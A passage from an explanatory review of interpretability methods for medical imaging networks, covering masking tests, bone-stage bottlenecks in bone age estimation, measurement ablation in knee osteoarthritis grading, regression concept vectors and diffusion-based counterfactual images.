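For birds, hiding the correct part affected the network's predictions barely more than hiding a wrong one. In one example, the network still predicted the tail's colour with the tail covered. In the artificial pictures, the network mostly used the correct location. Each shape there varied independently, so the network couldn't infer one from another. This suggests that correlated training labels were a major cause of the bird result.

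In the artificial pictures, though, Raman and colleagues could completely reverse the predicted attribute by searching for the most damaging changes outside a shape. A network can be sensitive to an area that it doesn't need for telling normal images apart, as with the black background in Wang's hand X-rays.

The masking test would be easy to apply to knee X-rays. A researcher could cover the inner edge of the shin bone and check whether the predicted spur score for that edge changes more than the other nine scores.

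### Bone stages inferred from age

The Tanner-Whitehouse scheme is a natural candidate for a bottleneck because it already adds up scores for separate bones. *BoneAgeTW2* (Castillo Pinto, 2026) describes a system that finds the 20 bones in an X-ray and assigns each one a stage, using one shared network with a separate output layer for each bone. It then applies the scheme's points and takes a weighted average of two ages, one from the carpals (weight 0.25) and one from the other thirteen bones (weight 0.75).

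The system's report lists every bone with its stage, so a doctor can see which bones are ahead or behind. The training data, however, consist of 12,611 X-rays with an overall bone age and no stages for individual bones. Castillo Pinto fills the gap by giving each bone the most likely stage for a child of that bone age and sex:

$$\hat{k}_b=\arg\max_k\;\mathcal{N}\left(t\mid\mu_{b,s,k},\sigma_{b,s,k}\right)$$

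Here $t$ is the bone age of the whole hand, $s$ is the child's sex, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the age at which bone $b$ is in stage $k$. The formula does not depend on what the bone looks like.

Every boy with a bone age of 120 months therefore gets the same 20 labels. If one boy's radius is a year behind the rest of his hand, the label for that bone still describes a typical radius. The labels remove the differences between bones that the report should show. A network could predict the labels perfectly by estimating the child's age from each bone, without learning the criteria for the stages. Castillo Pinto acknowledges that the labels are expected stages, not measured ones, but hopes that what the network learns will match the real stages.

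No results settle this yet. The paper gives an average error of 10 to 14 months, compared with 6.9 for Deeplasia, but states that all its performance figures are expected, not measured. Its plan is for a radiologist to stage the bones in 300 X-rays. The most informative comparison would be between children with the same overall bone age, because a network that only estimates age couldn't identify which of them has a delayed radius.

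### Measurements beside the image

*Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) computes 50 measurements of the gap, the spurs and the sclerosis, then gives them to a classifier of the five grades along with the X-ray. Because the classifier also receives the X-ray, it can use anything else in the image.

They tested the system's reliance on the measurements by setting them to zero. They scored the grades by weighted kappa, which penalises large mistakes more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The full system reached 0.84, and zeroing all 50 measurements lowered this by 0.10. A separate model that had only the measurements reached 0.63, so the measurements alone were less useful than the image.

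Zeroing the gap measurements alone had almost the same effect as zeroing everything. The share of knees that the system recognised fell from 88% to 0% for grade 4 and from 76% to 19% for grade 3. Because Irfan and colleagues had standardised the measurements, zero means average, so the system received an X-ray of a badly narrowed knee together with average gap measurements. This is good evidence that the system uses the gap measurements.

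Removing the spur or sclerosis measurements changed kappa by less than 0.01. Irfan and colleagues argue that this order of importance matches how doctors grade knees. The order also matches how well the system measured each feature. Its gap widths agreed closely with manual measurements (reliability of 0.87), but its spur grades had an average kappa of only 0.38, and its sclerosis detector was little better than chance (AUROC of 0.61). The classifier may have made little use of the sclerosis measurement because it was inaccurate, and detected sclerosis from the image instead.

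### Regression concept vectors

Most networks have no layer of named features, so a researcher has to look for them in the network's activations. Koh and colleagues tried this on their ordinary knee network by fitting a linear model that predicts each radiologist's score from the activations. The predictions correlated with the scores at 0.72 on average, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck networks. They warn that even an accurate fit wouldn't show that the network uses a feature to assign its grade.

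Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, add a step that tests for use:

1. Measure a continuous feature $c_j$, such as gap width in millimetres, on a set of images.
2. Run the images through the network and record the activations $\Phi(x_j)$ of one layer.
3. Fit a linear regression $c_j\approx v_C\cdot\Phi(x_j)$. The vector $v_C$ is the direction in which the fitted feature increases fastest.
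4. For each test image, calculate how the output changes along that direction:

$$S_{C,i}=\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial \Phi(x_i)}\cdot v_C$$

Here $f$ is the network's output. Suppose a knee network has two activations and the fitted gap width is $0.6\,\Phi_1+0.8\,\Phi_2$. If the gradient of the grade is $(-0.5,\,0)$, the sensitivity is $0.6\times(-0.5)=-0.3$, so the predicted grade falls by 0.3 for each extra millimetre. (The vector $(0.6,\,0.8)$ has length 1. In general, one divides by the vector's squared length to get the change per millimetre.) A second network with the same activations but a gradient of $(0.8,\,-0.6)$ would have a sensitivity of $0.48-0.48=0$. Gap width is just as easy to read from this network's activations, but small changes along $(0.6,\,0.8)$ don't affect the grade.

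Graziani and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that detects tumours in small patches of lymph node tissue. The "regression" in the name refers to the continuous feature, but the formula works for any differentiable output, including a bone age. They measured the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei in 300 patches and combined the results into one score per feature:

$$Br=R^2\times\frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

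where $R^2$ describes the fit in step 3, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivities over the test images. They then scaled the scores so that the largest had a size of 1. Texture contrast scored 0.25, meaning that more contrast pushed the output towards "tumour". Texture correlation, which is high when neighbouring pixels have similar brightness, scored −1. Two measures of shape scored close to zero, and statistical tests couldn't distinguish them from random directions.

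The ratio $\hat\mu/\hat\sigma$ can be high for a feature with a small effect if that effect is consistent across images. A feature with an average sensitivity of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.001 has a ratio of 10. One with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a ratio of 2, although its average effect is 100 times larger. For a regression network, the average sensitivity in grades per millimetre is more informative.

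A layer can have many thousands of activations, so a regression on 300 images can match almost any list of numbers, and its $R^2$ means little unless the researcher calculates it on other images. Correlated features are a harder problem. If knees with narrow gaps usually have spurs, the fitted direction may include activations that respond only to spurs. The network would then appear sensitive to gap width even if it used only the spurs. Fitting the direction on knees in which the two features vary separately would reduce this problem.

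### Editing the image until the prediction changes

A counterfactual image is an edited version of a picture for which the network predicts a different, chosen value. Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, made such images for a network that predicts age from photographs of faces. The chosen value is a reference value, so one can ask how this face would have to change for the network to predict 80 instead of 20. Their main method uses a diffusion autoencoder, a generative network that compresses a picture into a code for its overall content and another for fine detail, then rebuilds it from both:

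1. Choose the reference value $\tilde{y}$ and encode the photograph.
2. Rebuild the picture from the codes and run the age network on it.
3. Adjust the content code to bring the prediction closer to $\tilde{y}$, with a small penalty for moving far from the original code.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the prediction is within 0.05 of $\tilde{y}$, on a scale where ages run from 0 to 1.
5. Compare the final picture with the original.

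The second method changes the pixels directly and uses a diffusion model to filter out meaningless noise. It mostly altered skin texture, for example by adding wrinkles. The autoencoder also changed the shape of the face, the teeth and the hair, and it often added glasses when making a young face look older.

Ha and Bender then tested the effect of glasses by using a separate image editor to add them to several faces, leaving the rest of each picture largely unchanged. The predicted age rose by seven years on average and by eleven in one case. This is more informative than a map that highlights the eyes, because it identifies the property and measures its effect in years. The separate edit was necessary because the autoencoder can change several features at once. In the step from 20 to 40 years for one face, it added an earring, reshaped the nose and smile, and slightly widened the neck.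 The prediction changed by 20 years, but the picture alone doesn't show how much of that change was due to the earring.

Regression makes this problem worse. A classifier's output changes as soon as the image crosses a decision boundary, but moving an age network's prediction from 20 to 80 may take a large edit. The generative model can also add changes that aren't needed to move the prediction, because it has learned which features usually occur together. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) also calls unintended changes to unrelated attributes a critical issue for medical images.

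Some edits may affect only the network under test. Ha and Bender ran the edited faces through a second age network. On the 0-to-1 scale, its predictions differed from the first network's by an average of 0.18 for the autoencoder and 0.26 for the pixel method. These gaps are large for pictures that should show a clear change in age. They may partly reflect real differences between the two networks, but they could also come from faint patterns that change only the first network's predictions.

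*Diffusion-based Counterfactual Augmentation* (Wang, Ru and colleagues, 2025) generated edited knee X-rays near the boundaries between grades and used them to train more accurate classifiers. Identifying which feature a network uses requires a narrower edit. *Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis* (2025) trains a generator to edit chest X-rays so that one anatomical structure reaches a target value, as measured by a second network. A knee version could narrow the gap between the bones from 5 to 3 millimetres and leave the bone spurs unchanged.

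Suppose a full counterfactual raises the predicted grade from 1 to 3 by narrowing the gap and adding a spur. Narrowing the gap alone raises the prediction by 0.4, and adding the spur alone raises it by 1.5. The network is therefore responding mainly to the spur, and the remaining 0.1 comes from combining the two edits. Before relying on these numbers, the researcher should have radiologists score all ten features on the original and edited X-rays without knowing which is which. If the radiologists also give higher sclerosis scores to the X-rays with the "gap only" edit, the 0.4 can't be attributed to the gap alone.
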